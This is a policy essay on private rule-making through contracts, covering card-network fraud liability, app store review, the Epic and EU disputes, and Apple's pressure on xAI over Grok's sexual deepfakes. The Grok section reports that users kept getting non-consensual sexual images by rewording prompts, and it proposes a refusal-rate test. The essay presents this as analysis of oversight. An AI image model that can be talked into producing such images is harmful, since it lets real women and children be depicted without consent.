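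### A rule that prices fraud

The networks tried a different approach to counterfeit cards by adding chips. A thief can copy a magnetic stripe onto a blank card because its data stays the same, but a chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes a copy far less useful. Moving the United States to chip cards required millions of new cards and terminals, and the Congressional Research Service's *The EMV Chip Card Transition* (2016) put the cost at $6 billion or more.

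Some other countries used government mandates to bring in chips. In the United States, the card networks did it partly by changing their own rules, according to the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the central bank. The networks announced in 2011 and 2012 that liability for fraud in shops would shift on 1 October 2015. Until then, the bank that issued the card generally bore the loss from a counterfeit. After that, the loss fell on whichever party had not adopted the chip. For example, a shop with an old terminal paid for the fraud if a thief used a counterfeit card there that had been copied from a chip card's stripe.

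This rule can be enforced without an assessor, because the payment record shows whether the card had a chip and whether the terminal could read it. The network recovers the money by reversing the payment. Merchants can decide whether to upgrade by comparing the yearly cost of new terminals with the counterfeit fraud they would otherwise have to cover. If terminals cost $4,000 a year, a restaurant that expects $500 of such fraud will keep its old ones, while an electronics shop that expects $30,000 will replace them.

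Merchants did reason this way. In Finextra's *US chip card debate heats up*, an executive of the hamburger chain Wendy's said that paying for the fraud would be much cheaper than buying new terminals. Keeping the old terminals would have broken a rule under a checklist, but the liability shift let Wendy's accept a small cost from fraud and leave the spending on new terminals to shops that thieves were more likely to target.

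Visa (2019) counted 392,000 American locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and 3.7 million in June 2019, about 80 percent of storefronts. Between September 2015 and March 2019, losses from counterfeit cards fell 87 percent at merchants that accepted chip cards and 62 percent across all merchants.

Central bank data on debit cards are less encouraging. Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration*, looked at dual-message networks, which approve and settle a payment in two separate steps. Visa and Mastercard run the largest of these. The rate of counterfeit fraud on dual-message networks had not declined since the move to chips, and the rate of all fraud in shops had risen. Issuers lost less per dollar spent, but merchants and cardholders lost more.

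Visa compared dollar losses on its own network in two single months, and the 87 percent figure leaves out merchants that had not upgraded. Hayashi measured the rate of debit card fraud over a longer period. Both sets of figures could be right, for instance if chips worked better for credit cards, but Visa's alone do not show that the rule reduced fraud overall.

*New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026) shows that between 2021 and 2023, fraud in shops fell on dual-message networks but rose on single-message networks, which approve and settle in one step. Fraud in online and telephone sales, where a chip gives no protection, kept rising on both. The Kansas City Fed found that the online fraud rate rose by less than 3 cents per $100 from 2015 to 2017 and then fell until 2019, although many people had expected chips to push thieves online at once. One possible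 reason for the small rise is that thieves could still use counterfeit cards in many shops.

The shift clearly changed who pays. In an early study, the Kansas City Fed found that merchants' loss rate on signature payments in shops rose sixfold, though it expected the rate to fall as more merchants bought chip terminals. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* has tracked all debit card fraud at banks with assets above $10 billion since 2011. PPC Land's *Banks profit six times their costs* and the Merchants Payments Coalition's *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants* give its figures for the share of losses that merchants and banks bear, with the remainder falling on cardholders.

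| Year | Merchants' share of losses | Banks' share | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 38.3% | 59.8% | 1.9% |
| 2021 | 46.9% | 33.4% | 19.7% |
| 2023 | 49.9% | 28.3% | 21.8% |

The chip rule explains only part of this. Merchants have long borne much of the loss from online fraud, so their share would have grown with online shopping anyway. The growth in the remaining share is more troubling, because cardholders had no say in the rules and cannot reduce their losses by buying better terminals, as merchants can.

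Pricing works for payment cards because each loss has a dollar value, appears within weeks and can be traced to a known transaction. Insurers who want to price AI risk would need similar data. A price also affects a firm's behaviour only if the firm can pay it, so pricing suits frequent small losses better than a rare disaster that would bankrupt whoever caused it.

### Complaints about who writes the rules

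The Merchants Payments Coalition, a lobbying group, argues that Visa and Mastercard keep moving fraud costs from banks onto merchants, and that merchants already pay for fraud through the fees on each debit card payment. According to a summary of Federal Reserve figures by the law firm Orrick (2026), merchants' banks paid $34.12 billion in 2023 to the banks that issued the debit cards, and merchants and their banks paid the card networks another $12.95 billion. Fraud came to 17.6 cents per $100 spent.

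This looks like capture, since the networks write the rules, earn fees on each payment and leave most fraud losses to others. The networks can answer that a merchant could avoid the new liability by installing a chip terminal, and that a bank that had not issued chip cards remained liable. Visa's figures suggest that merchants who upgraded suffered much less counterfeit fraud. The rule gave banks and merchants a reason to adopt safer technology, but the networks chose when it took effect, and merchants had little power to change the date.

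A Florida supermarket and other retailers filed an antitrust suit in 2016, alleging that the networks had conspired to impose the same liability shift on the same day. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Agree to $199.5 Million Settlement Over Chargeback Rules* (2025) reported that the two networks had agreed to settle, which leaves open whether the rule was lawful.

A larger case over card fees has changed the rules themselves. In June 2026 a judge gave preliminary approval to a settlement that could save merchants more than $200 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Visa, Mastercard Amped-Up Swipe-Fee Deal Wins Judge's Nod* (2026). Another judge had rejected a $30 billion version in 2024. Merchants will be able to refuse some categories of credit card and add surcharges more freely. Visa (2026) said the deal would give merchants of all sizes "meaningful relief". Merchants had won nothing comparable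 through their seats on the Council's advisory board, though the Council has no power over fees.

Small merchants have a separate complaint, because part of the cost of compliance is fixed. The cheapest approved scan in the study by Rahaman and colleagues cost $250 a year. That is 0.5 percent of revenue for a shop that sells $50,000 a year online and 0.005 percent for one that sells $5 million. A small shop may also have to hire someone to answer the questionnaire and fix what the scan finds.

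Exclusion also hurts a small shop more, because a large retailer can usually find another acquirer. An acquirer can put a merchant on MATCH, Mastercard's list of terminated merchants, for failing to comply with PCI DSS, and the entry stays there for five years. The merchant cannot remove itself, but Mastercard will delete the entry early if the acquirer confirms that the merchant now complies. The merchant therefore depends on the bank that dropped it.

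### The same contracts applied to lawful content

A chain of contracts built for one purpose can be used to enforce other rules. In December 2020 the *New York Times* published a column about videos of child abuse and rape on the pornography site Pornhub. Within days, faster than most regulators could have acted, Mastercard and Visa stopped processing payments on the site. Pornhub then removed all videos uploaded by unverified users, which were most of its collection.

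Mastercard extended its rules to all adult sites in October 2021. Acquirers had to confirm that each site checked the age and identity of the people who uploaded or appeared in its content, kept proof of their consent, and reviewed the material before publishing it. These checks address serious crimes. They also burden performers and sites whose work is legal, and banks may decide that serving adult sites is not worth the trouble. OnlyFans, a subscription site that many sex workers rely on, announced in August 2021 that it would ban sexually explicit content and blamed its banks. It reversed the decision within a week, after its users protested.

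In July 2025, Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, asked payment companies to stop serving stores that sold games depicting rape and incest. Valve, which runs the game store Steam, removed some titles and banned content that might break the rules of payment processors or card networks. Itch.io, a smaller store, hid thousands of adult games, including many unrelated to the complaint, from its search results while it reviewed them.

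Mastercard replied that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allows all lawful purchases. Visa said it does not make moral judgements about legal purchases. Valve disputed Mastercard's account, saying that Mastercard had refused to speak to it directly and that Valve's payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage the brand.

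All of these statements may be accurate. A network can write a vague rule and never apply it to a particular game. A processor that fears a fine then reads the rule broadly, and a store that fears losing its processor reads it more broadly still. The developer loses sales but has no contract with the network or the processor, so it cannot easily appeal to either. The networks can fairly say that they need some way to keep illegal material off their systems. But merchants cannot clearly tell what a rule about brand damage allows, whereas they can at least read the published requirements of PCI DSS.

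### Courts and state laws

Courts can review these arrangements, but merchants rarely ask them to. Genesco, an American footwear retailer, did so after hackers had access to its network from December 2009 to December 2010. Visa charged Genesco's two acquirers, Wells Fargo and Fifth Third, and both passed the bill on, for a total of $13,298,900.16 (Pinsent Masons, 2013). Genesco had to pay because it had promised to repay the banks for any penalties Visa imposed on them (BakerHostetler, *Visa Loses Motion to Dismiss in Genesco Case*).

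Genesco had no contract with Visa, so it sued partly by asserting the banks' rights against Visa. It argued that Visa had ignored its own rules. According to Digital Transactions, those rules set conditions for holding a bank liable, including at least 10,000 compromised accounts and a PCI violation that led to the theft. Genesco said Visa had met none of them. It also claimed that its servers restarted regularly and overwrote the files that might have contained card numbers, so the hackers could not have taken those numbers.

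The US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee allowed the case to proceed. Mondaq's *Genesco Testing Legality of Visa's Fine for Lack of PCI Compliance* describes the broader argument that Genesco then made. Under California law, a contract can set damages in advance only if they are a reasonable estimate of the loss. Genesco said that Visa's fines were meant to punish, and that Visa's internal documents proved it. The case settled before a court ruled on this. The same argument could be used against any private regime that relies on fines. To deter a firm that it seldom catches, a rule-maker must set the fine above the loss from one violation, and such a fine is hard to defend as compensation.

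Banks have also sued merchants over the theft of data from cards they issued, usually without success. After thieves took card data from BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of American stores, credit unions claimed that the contracts between BJ's, its acquirer and Visa existed partly for their benefit. The highest court in Massachusetts rejected this in 2009 because BJ's contract with its acquirer barred third parties from enforcing it. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled against banks that had sued Schnuck Markets, a grocery chain, reasoning that they had accepted the networks' system for sharing losses when they joined. A few claims have been allowed to proceed. In 2013 another appeals court let banks pursue a negligence claim against Heartland, a payment processor whose breach exposed more than 100 million cards.

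Three states gave issuers a firmer basis for such claims or wrote the standard into law. Minnesota was the first. CU Times' *Minnesota Becomes First State to Require PCI Data* (2007) reported that firms handling more than 20,000 card payments a year would have to repay banks for blocking and replacing cards if they stored data improperly and suffered a breach. *Minnesota's PCI Law* (Graves, 2008) explains that the state took only one rule from PCI DSS, the ban on keeping sensitive data such as verification codes after a payment. When banks sued Target, which is based in Minnesota, a federal judge let their claim under this law go ahead, and Target later settled.

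Nevada's 2009 law, described in Mondaq's *Washington Becomes Third State to Enact a Law Connected to PCI DSS*, went furthest of the three state laws by requiring all businesses in the state that accept cards to comply with PCI DSS. The law refers to the current version, so when the Council amends the standard, Nevada's legal requirements change without a vote by the legislature.

Washington's 2010 law lets banks recover the cost of replacing cards after a breach, but not from a firm that passed a PCI assessment within the previous year, and nobody can revoke that assessment afterwards. The card networks instead decide after a breach whether the merchant had complied. Washington's rule gives firms a strong reason to get assessed and some certainty about what they will owe. It also protects a firm that a lenient assessor passed by mistake, which leaves the banks to pay for the new cards.

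## App store review as a condition of sale

To sell an iPhone app, a developer pays Apple a $99 registration fee and accepts the Apple Developer Program License Agreement. The agreement binds the developer to the App Review Guidelines, which cover safety, performance, business, design and legal compliance. Apple writes both documents and decides when to revise them. Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* announced one revision on 18 August 2026 and invited developers to review and accept it. A small developer can't realistically bargain over the terms, so it must accept them or stop selling.

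Card security rules pass through a standards council, several networks, acquirers and assessors. Apple fills all of those roles itself. It writes the rules, owns the only iPhone app store in most countries, checks each app and hears the first appeal. This removes some weaknesses of the card system. Developers neither choose nor pay their reviewer, so they cannot shop around for a lenient one, and Apple interprets rules that it wrote. But no other party to the contracts can correct Apple when a rule or decision favours Apple.

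When an app carries content from its users, Guideline 1.2 requires the developer to filter objectionable material, let users report it, block abusive users and publish contact details. This works like a weak flow-down clause, because the developer has to police its users to stay in the store.

### From submission to removal

Apple (2021) described its app review process in a letter to Senator Mike Lee and Representative Ken Buck, who had asked why it removed Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives. Review begins when a developer submits a new app or an update. Automated systems look for signs of malware, privacy problems and breaches of sanctions, and then a reviewer examines the app. Apple had hundreds of full-time reviewers, who worked in more than 80 languages and finished most reviews within 48 hours.

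If the app fails, the reviewer sends the developer a message that names the guideline it violated and explains why. The developer can fix the problem and resubmit, or appeal to Apple's App Review Board, whose investigators look at the app's history and uphold or reverse the decision. Cases that might set a precedent can go to Apple's Executive Review Board, which is made up of experts and senior staff.

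Apple can review an approved app again after a customer complaint, a press report or a tip from the authorities. On 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol, Apple told Parler to remove specific posts that encouraged violence and gave it 24 hours to explain how it would improve its moderation. Apple judged the reply insufficient and removed the app. People who had already installed Parler could keep using it, and its website still worked. By 14 April, Parler had changed its app and moderation, and Apple agreed to let it back into the App Store.

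The heaviest sanction is to terminate the developer's account, which ends access for all of that developer's apps. Apple has no schedule of fines like Mastercard's, so in the earlier model of compliance F is close to zero and a developer that looks only at money complies when

C < p × e × V

V is very large for a bank whose customers rely on its app, but a fraudster who can open another account for $99 loses little when Apple closes the old one. Closing accounts deters fraudsters only if Apple also makes it hard for them to return. In 2025 it rejected more than 138,000 attempts to enrol as a developer.

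Google Play, the main store for Android phones, follows a similar procedure. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on each app it publishes and rechecks them afterwards. The main difference is that Android users can install apps from websites and other stores, so a developer that Google excludes from Play can still reach them.

Google has nevertheless extended some controls to those outside apps. Play Protect, a scanner built into Android, checks apps from any source, and in 2025 it blocked 266 million risky attempts to install apps from sources such as browsers and messaging apps. Google is also introducing identity checks for developers who distribute outside Play, with a lighter version for students and hobbyists whose apps go to a limited number of devices. Android therefore separates a security check that covers the whole device from a longer list of store rules that a developer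 can avoid by selling elsewhere, whereas Apple has traditionally combined the two.

### The figures for 2025

Apple publishes yearly App Store statistics because it agreed to in 2021 to settle a class action by developers, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025). The table combines Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* with 2024 figures from MacRumors, 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024* and heise online's *Apple's App Store transparency report*.

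| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 7,771,599 | 9,100,620 |
| Submissions rejected | 1,931,400 (25%) | 2,093,244 (23%) |
| Submissions approved after a rejection | 295,109 | 387,087 |
| Apps removed | 82,509 | 166,899 |
| Appeals against removal | 26,224 | 26,305 |
| Developer accounts terminated | 146,747 | 193,035 |

In its 2021 letter, Apple said it reviewed more than 100,000 submissions a week and rejected about 40 percent, mostly because the apps crashed or had other bugs. That is at least 2 million rejections a year, about as many as in 2025, when there were far more submissions. The totals don't show whether the rejection rate fell because developers became better at meeting the rules or because reviewers became more lenient.

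Poor quality is still the main reason Apple rejects apps. In 2025 Apple cited its performance rules, which cover matters such as crashes and incomplete apps, in 65 percent of rejections. It cited legal rules, including those on privacy, in 24 percent, design rules in 20 percent, business rules in 14 percent and safety rules in 7 percent. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one submission can break rules in more than one category.

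The letter also said that about 80 percent of rejected apps were later approved. In 2025 there were only 18 approvals after rejection for every 100 rejections, but this counts submissions, so an app that fails three times before it passes adds three rejections and one approval. If 80 percent of rejected apps were still eventually approved, the average rejected app would have to fail about four times. More likely, a smaller share of rejected apps now gets approved, perhaps because more of them are spam.

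Removals doubled, mostly because Apple removed 90,608 apps for fraud and 72,271 in a clean-up of outdated apps. It removed about 4,000 for all other reasons, including copyright, pornography and spam.

Developers rarely win an appeal once Apple has removed an app. In 2025, Apple received 26,305 such appeals and restored 423 apps, or 1.6 percent. Of 10,127 appeals against terminated accounts, 499 succeeded, or 4.9 percent. Apple says the rates are low because most of these cases involve fraud or illegality. That is plausible, but Apple's own staff decide the appeals, and the rates would also be low if they seldom admitted mistakes. An outside panel could settle the question by rechecking a random sample of appeals. Rejections are more common than removals or terminations, but Apple does not publish how many developers appeal them.

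European law also requires platforms to offer business users an internal complaint system. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* records only 48 complaints in the year to July 2025, which took an average of four days each to handle.

Google publishes less about individual decisions. Google (2026) reported that in 2025 it blocked more than 1.75 million policy-violating apps from Play and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. According to TechSpot, the figures for 2024 were 2.36 million apps and 158,000 accounts.

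### Why rejections do not measure harm prevented

Google presented its drop in rejections as a sign that its defences discourage bad actors. Apple's rejections rose by 8 percent over the same year, and Apple presented that as success too. Since either a rise or a fall can be presented as success, we cannot tell from the number of rejections whether users are safer.

The number of harmful apps that get through matters more to users than the number blocked. Suppose one store receives 100,000 harmful submissions and blocks 90,000, while another receives 20,000 and blocks 19,000. The first store blocks nearly five times as many, but 10,000 harmful apps reach its customers, compared with 1,000 at the second. Neither Apple nor Google can publish the number it missed, because it doesn't know about those apps. Most rejections are also for faults that would annoy customers but not hurt them, and some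 may keep out apps that customers would have liked.

The $2.2 billion in Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) comes largely from the company's payment checks, which catch things like stolen credit cards. The figure is therefore weak evidence about app review, even though it looks closer to a measure of harm.

A more useful figure in the same announcement is the nearly 59,000 apps that Apple removed in 2025 after their developers changed them to commit financial fraud. These apps had passed review as something harmless, such as a calculator or puzzle. Like a yearly PCI assessment, a check before sale cannot catch later changes. Apple eventually found these apps, but it did not report how long they had been on sale or how much they took from customers. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats*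 (2026) noted that deceptive apps still sometimes get past the reviewers.

Outsiders have found errors that Apple missed. In 2021 the *Washington Post* examined the 1,000 highest-grossing apps in the App Store and judged nearly 2 percent of them to be scams. A market research firm estimated that these apps had taken $48 million from customers. The apps were among the most visible in the store, so Apple had every chance to notice them.

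Privacy labels have a different weakness because developers fill them in themselves. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) compared versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after Apple tightened its privacy rules. It found that some labels were inaccurate or misleading, especially on less popular apps, and that some apps computed a shared identifier for tracking a device, which Apple's rules forbid. Apple's changes did stop apps from reading the iPhone's advertising identifier without permission. The operating system enforces this protection, so it does not depend on a reviewer to catch violations.

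Both studies are several years old, so they don't measure today's error rate. Researchers could measure it by submitting apps with planted violations, much as others tested the scanning services that certify online shops.

### Epic Games and the price of a link

Apple takes a commission, usually 15 to 30 percent, on digital goods sold in apps, and nothing on physical goods. It also sells its own music, games and video, so the commission raises costs for some of its rivals. To protect the commission, Apple required apps to sell digital goods through its own payment system. Guideline 3.1.1 barred them from including links or buttons to other payment methods.

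Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite* and runs its own games store, challenged these rules in 2020. It added its own payment option to *Fortnite*, Apple removed the game, and Epic sued. In 2021 a federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, rejected Epic's antitrust claims and let Apple keep its payment requirement. But she found that the ban on links broke the state's unfair competition law because it kept customers from learning about lower prices, and she ordered Apple to lift it.

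The order took effect in January 2024, after the Supreme Court declined to hear appeals from either side. Apple then allowed links but charged 27 percent on anything a customer bought within seven days of following one. According to an opinion by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reprinted in Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Apple took 3 percentage points off its usual 30 percent, although it knew that developers would pay more than that to process the payments themselves.

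Suppose processing costs a developer 5 percent. On a $10 sale through Apple's system, the developer keeps $7. Through a link, it keeps $6.80 after paying $2.70 to Apple and 50 cents for processing. It also loses customers who give up along the way, which Apple's staff called "breakage". If one in ten gives up, the developer averages $6.12 per attempted sale. Even if Apple charged no commission on linked sales, the developer would earn more through Apple's system if more than about 26 percent of customers gave up on the link.

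Apple studied this effect and considered either charging no commission but tightly restricting links, or charging a commission with few restrictions. It chose to charge the commission and impose the tight restrictions. Developers could show only one link, away from the pages where customers normally buy, and had to use one of five approved wordings. A "button" had to match the colour of the page behind it, so it didn't look like a button. Customers who followed the link saw a full-screen warning that Apple was not responsible for the privacy or security of their purchase. Apple's staff had discussed how to make this screen "scarier".

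In April 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt, barred it from charging any commission on these purchases, and referred the company and one of its officers for criminal investigation. The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding that December but ruled that a permanent ban on all commissions went too far. It told the lower court to reconsider the remedy and allowed Apple to stop developers from making their own payment links more prominent than Apple's.

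The commission rate is still undecided. In August 2026 Apple proposed 5 to 15 percent (Moon, 2026, *Apple proposes taking a 5-to-15 percent cut from external App Store payments*). It also tried to pause the rate-setting process, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused and accused Apple of "delay, delay, delay" (Swift and May, 2026, *Apple loses bid to stay app commission process*). Apple (2026) says it currently charges no commission on purchases through links in the United States and will not charge one while the Supreme Court considers the case.

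The Supreme Court will hear the case on 11 January 2027 (*Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026), and The Next Web expects a ruling by June (*Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over the App Store contempt finding*). The Court agreed to decide only whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an order that does not mention the conduct at issue. Apple points out that the original order never mentioned commissions. The Ninth Circuit answered that, without this power, a company could keep inventing workarounds and the court would have to ban each one separately. A win for Apple would not establish that a 27 percent commission was fair.

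Epic had more success against Google, even though Android was the more open system. Law360's *'No Time To Waste' On Google Antitrust Reports, Judge Says* describes a three-year injunction over Google's app store policies and says the judge wants monthly reports on it. In August 2026 he also ordered Google to shorten the steps for finding rival stores, which he said contained "anti-competitive friction" (Law360's *'Anticompetitive Friction'*). The freedom to install apps from elsewhere is less useful when the system's owner adds such friction.

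### New terms in Europe

The European Union changed Apple's rules by statute. The Digital Markets Act, which Apple has had to follow since March 2024, requires the largest platforms to allow rival app stores and to let developers tell customers about offers elsewhere. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting such messages. Apple changed its terms that June, and MacRumors' *Apple's Latest App Store Changes Satisfy EU, No More Fines Coming* (2025) reported that the Commission was ready to accept them, which would spare Apple daily fines.

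Negotiations continued for another year. Apple (2026) announced in August that new terms, in force from 1 October, resolved its disagreements with the Commission over business terms and distribution outside the App Store. Lovejoy (2026), in *Apple's long-running app store battle with the EU*, also wrote that the dispute appeared to be over. The new terms replace several fees with a single commission for each way of selling. The table's last column again assumes that developers who don't use Apple's payment system spend 5 percent on processing.

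| How the customer buys | Standard commission | Reduced commission | Developer keeps from $10, standard and reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's payment system | 26% | 15% | $7.40 and $8.50 |
| Another payment system inside the app | 20% | 10% | $7.50 and $8.50 |
| A link from the app to a website | 15% | 10% | $8.00 and $8.50 |
| An app from outside the App Store | 5% | None listed | $9.00 |

A large developer gains 60 cents on a $10 sale by using a link, and comes out ahead if no more than 7.5 percent of its customers abandon the purchase. But Apple says the vast majority of developers qualify for the reduced rate, and at this processing cost they gain nothing from a link or another payment system. They benefit only if they can process payments for less than 5 percent or leave the App Store entirely. Developers must also keep their choice of payment options for 12 months, so they cannot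 easily experiment.

Distributing apps outside Apple's App Store has become easier. A company can now run a rival store or distribute apps from its website if, for instance, it has passed a financial audit, has venture funding from an established investor or is a nonprofit. An individual with no company or audited accounts may still be unable to do either. TechRadar's *Apple just got slapped for 'non-competitive conduct' by Australia's top court* reports that an Australian court has ordered Apple to allow rival stores, so developers there may get similar options.

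### How far the security defence succeeded

Apple defends its control mainly on security grounds. It argues that no store operator takes responsibility for an app that people download from a website, so a criminal could harm users for a long time before anyone noticed. Apple's *Update on apps distributed in the European Union* describes the iPhone's software and the App Store as parts of one integrated system.

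American courts accepted much of this for the store itself, but not for the rules on links. Judge Gonzalez Rogers found in 2021 that security and privacy were legitimate reasons for keeping distribution in one store, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in 2023. On the links, the Ninth Circuit said security was irrelevant to whether Apple had disobeyed an order, and upheld the finding that Apple's security reasons were a pretext.

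The evidence for pretext was that Apple applied its precautions selectively. It said that links that log a customer in automatically were dangerous because they could pass on private information, but it let developers use them for other purposes. It warned customers who left an app to pay for digital goods, but not those who paid an outside company for physical goods, on which Apple earns no commission. Anyone who doubts the reasons for a private safety rule can check whether the rule-maker takes the same precautions where it has no money at stake.

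In Europe, Apple's store is no longer the only source of apps for its devices, but Apple has kept a narrower security check. The Digital Markets Act allows measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate to protect the device. Under the 2026 terms, all apps from outside the App Store must still pass what Apple calls notarization, a basic review for serious threats and for whether the app works. To protect children, the terms also require an App Store app to involve a parent before a user under 18 buys anything through an outside payment system, and bar it from sending a child under 13 to a website to pay. Apple says it developed these measures with the Commission.

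This compromise suggests that a company can review apps for security without controlling prices or every store that sells them. Apple is still a chokepoint, because an app that fails notarization cannot reach European iPhones through any store.

### How developers forced changes

Developers had few commercial options against Apple because most could not afford to give up iPhone customers. *Counter-orchestration in Platform Ecosystems* examines how some of them still won changes to Apple's rules. It traces those rules from 2009 to 2024, focusing on 2015 to 2022. The evidence includes testimony, regulators' papers, interviews and 767 court documents from the Epic case, including internal emails and presentations that neither company had meant to publish.

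The study found that large developers started and directed the campaigns. They could use five tactics outside the market: lobbying, lawsuits, publicity, coalitions and deliberate confrontation. Epic's change to *Fortnite* is an example of confrontation, and the Coalition for App Fairness brought developers together to press for new rules.

Three processes then reinforced one another. In the first two, which the study calls the collective action cycle and the exposure cycle, an attack by a large developer drew responses from smaller developers, users, regulators and the press, which made the complaint more credible and more widely known. The third, long-term accumulation, took years, as each dispute left critics better able to keep up the pressure even if Apple had conceded little at the time.

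Two lawsuits against Apple fit this account. A group of developers brought a class action in 2019 and settled it without changing the ban on links. Epic litigated for years at its own expense and got the ban lifted for all developers who sell in the American store. But the study covers one company during a period in which the developers succeeded, so it cannot show how often such campaigns fail. It also gives small developers little reason to expect help with complaints that don't interest a company the size of Epic or Spotify. A large developer might fight hard over commissions, which cost it a great deal, and ignore a slow or unfair appeal process that mainly hurts others.

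### Removals for governments

Governments also use Apple's power to remove apps from its store. Apple removed 2,045 apps at governments' request in 2025. Russia accounted for 1,213 of these, up from 171 a year earlier, while removals for China fell from 1,307 to 196. Apple normally removes such an app only in the country whose government requested it.

These totals mix censorship with ordinary regulation. heise online found that 1,131 of the 2024 removals in China were games without the licence that Chinese law requires. Russia has also demanded the removal of VPNs, which let people reach websites the state has blocked, and Apple took several down in July 2024. One demand to Apple was enough to stop new downloads, so the authorities did not have to find each person who used a VPN.

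All 39 American removals in the 2025 report were of apps from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Congress had barred app stores from distributing them, and Apple restored them on 13 February 2025 after an executive order. The removals were based on a public law, which ByteDance challenged in court.

Informal government pressure is harder to see. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app on which people reported sightings of US immigration agents. Attorney General Pam Bondi said the government had demanded the removal. Apple cited safety risks reported by law enforcement and treated the app as a breach of its guidelines. The US total in Apple's count of government demands consists entirely of ByteDance apps, so it does not include ICEBlock.

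The broad wording of the guidelines makes this possible, as it did with the card networks' rules on lawful content. A ban on "objectionable" material can cover calls to violence on Parler, sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, or an app that officials dislike. A developer can ask a court to review a government's legal ban on its app. But if Apple removes the app under its own rules after a request from officials, the developer appeals first to Apple, and to challenge the government, the developer must show that official pressure caused the removal.

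## Apple, Grok and apps that make sexual deepfakes

In January 2026 Apple applied its broad ban on offensive content to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People were using xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of others without their consent, and Apple refused to approve updates to the Grok app until xAI did more to prevent it. This is the clearest case so far of a contract chain enforcing a safety rule on a frontier developer.

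### From complaint to approval

Early in the year, users made large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women, and some of children, and shared them on X, Musk's social network. On 9 January, Senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. AppleInsider's *Senators tell Apple to remove X, Grok from App Store* reported that the senators framed this as a request for the companies to enforce their own terms of service.

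The senators also warned that inaction would undermine Apple and Google's claim, in public and in court, that app stores are safer than direct downloads, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*. Apple had relied on that claim against Epic Games. The senators added that both companies had quickly removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement when the Department of Homeland Security pressed them.

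Apple described its response in a letter to the senators on 30 January, but the public learned of it only in April, when NBC News obtained the letter. 9to5Mac reported that Apple had contacted the teams behind X and Grok after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage, and had required a plan for better moderation. According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, Apple found both apps in violation of its guidelines and rejected xAI's first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". After xAI revised both apps, Apple decided that X had largely fixed its violations but Grok had not. It rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app. After further talks and changes, it approved a later version.

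The exchange took less than a month. Every update to an iPhone app already needs Apple's approval, so Apple could act without a new rule, a court order or proof that xAI had broken the law. But Grok stayed in the App Store throughout, as MacTech complained in *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026). People could still download a version that Apple considered in breach of its rules while the two companies argued over the next one.

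Apple also judged the X and Grok apps separately, although X users could make images with Grok too. It reviewed each app and its controls, not the model behind both.

### How much Apple changed

xAI announced several restrictions in January. It limited image editing to paying subscribers, made it harder to edit pictures of real people and blocked image generation in some jurisdictions. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* calls Apple the instigator of the changes, which gives it too much credit. Blocking a feature in some places and not others looks more like a response to local law than to Apple's guidelines.

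xAI was also under pressure from people with legal powers. The California Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* set out a demand that the company immediately stop creating and distributing such images, and stop helping others to do so. This covered Grok wherever people used it, while Apple's contract covered only the iPhone and iPad apps. Google had received the same request as Apple and could have threatened to remove Grok from the main Android store. Apple's letter covers Apple's own dealings with xAI, so it cannot show how much of the effect was due to Google or to the authorities.

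It is also hard to tell how much Grok's behaviour changed. MacRumors reported that the number of sexualised deepfakes made with Grok and posted on X appeared to have fallen significantly by April. But NBC News found that Grok could still make similar images, and that some users had simply reworded their prompts. The number of posts could have fallen because Grok was refusing more requests or because users had stopped sharing the results in public.

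A better test would give Grok the same prompts before Apple's first demand, after each update and again some months later. It would show, for example, whether the share of abusive requests Grok refused rose from 10 percent to 95 percent or only to 40 percent. The testers would need to try the website as well as the apps, because Apple has no say over what people do in a browser. Grok runs on xAI's servers, so xAI could apply a new safeguard to all users or only to those who use the app. A safeguard that covered only the app could satisfy Apple while abusers switched to the website to make the same images.

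### Whether xAI got special treatment

Apple got at least some changes within weeks, and xAI had to satisfy Apple to keep updating its iPhone app. This can be read as private pressure working where public demands had failed, but Apple acted after public complaints and press reports, and the senators had given it a reason to worry about Apple's own court cases. Public pressure may have worked because it reached a company that could deny xAI something it needed.

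A less flattering interpretation is that Apple let a powerful developer negotiate when it would have removed a small developer's app. Apple removed Parler after a single inadequate plan, but gave xAI at least two more attempts after its first fix fell short. 9to5Mac's *Apple pulls AI image apps from the App Store* reports that Apple had earlier removed several little-known image apps after journalists found them advertising that they could make non-consensual nudes.

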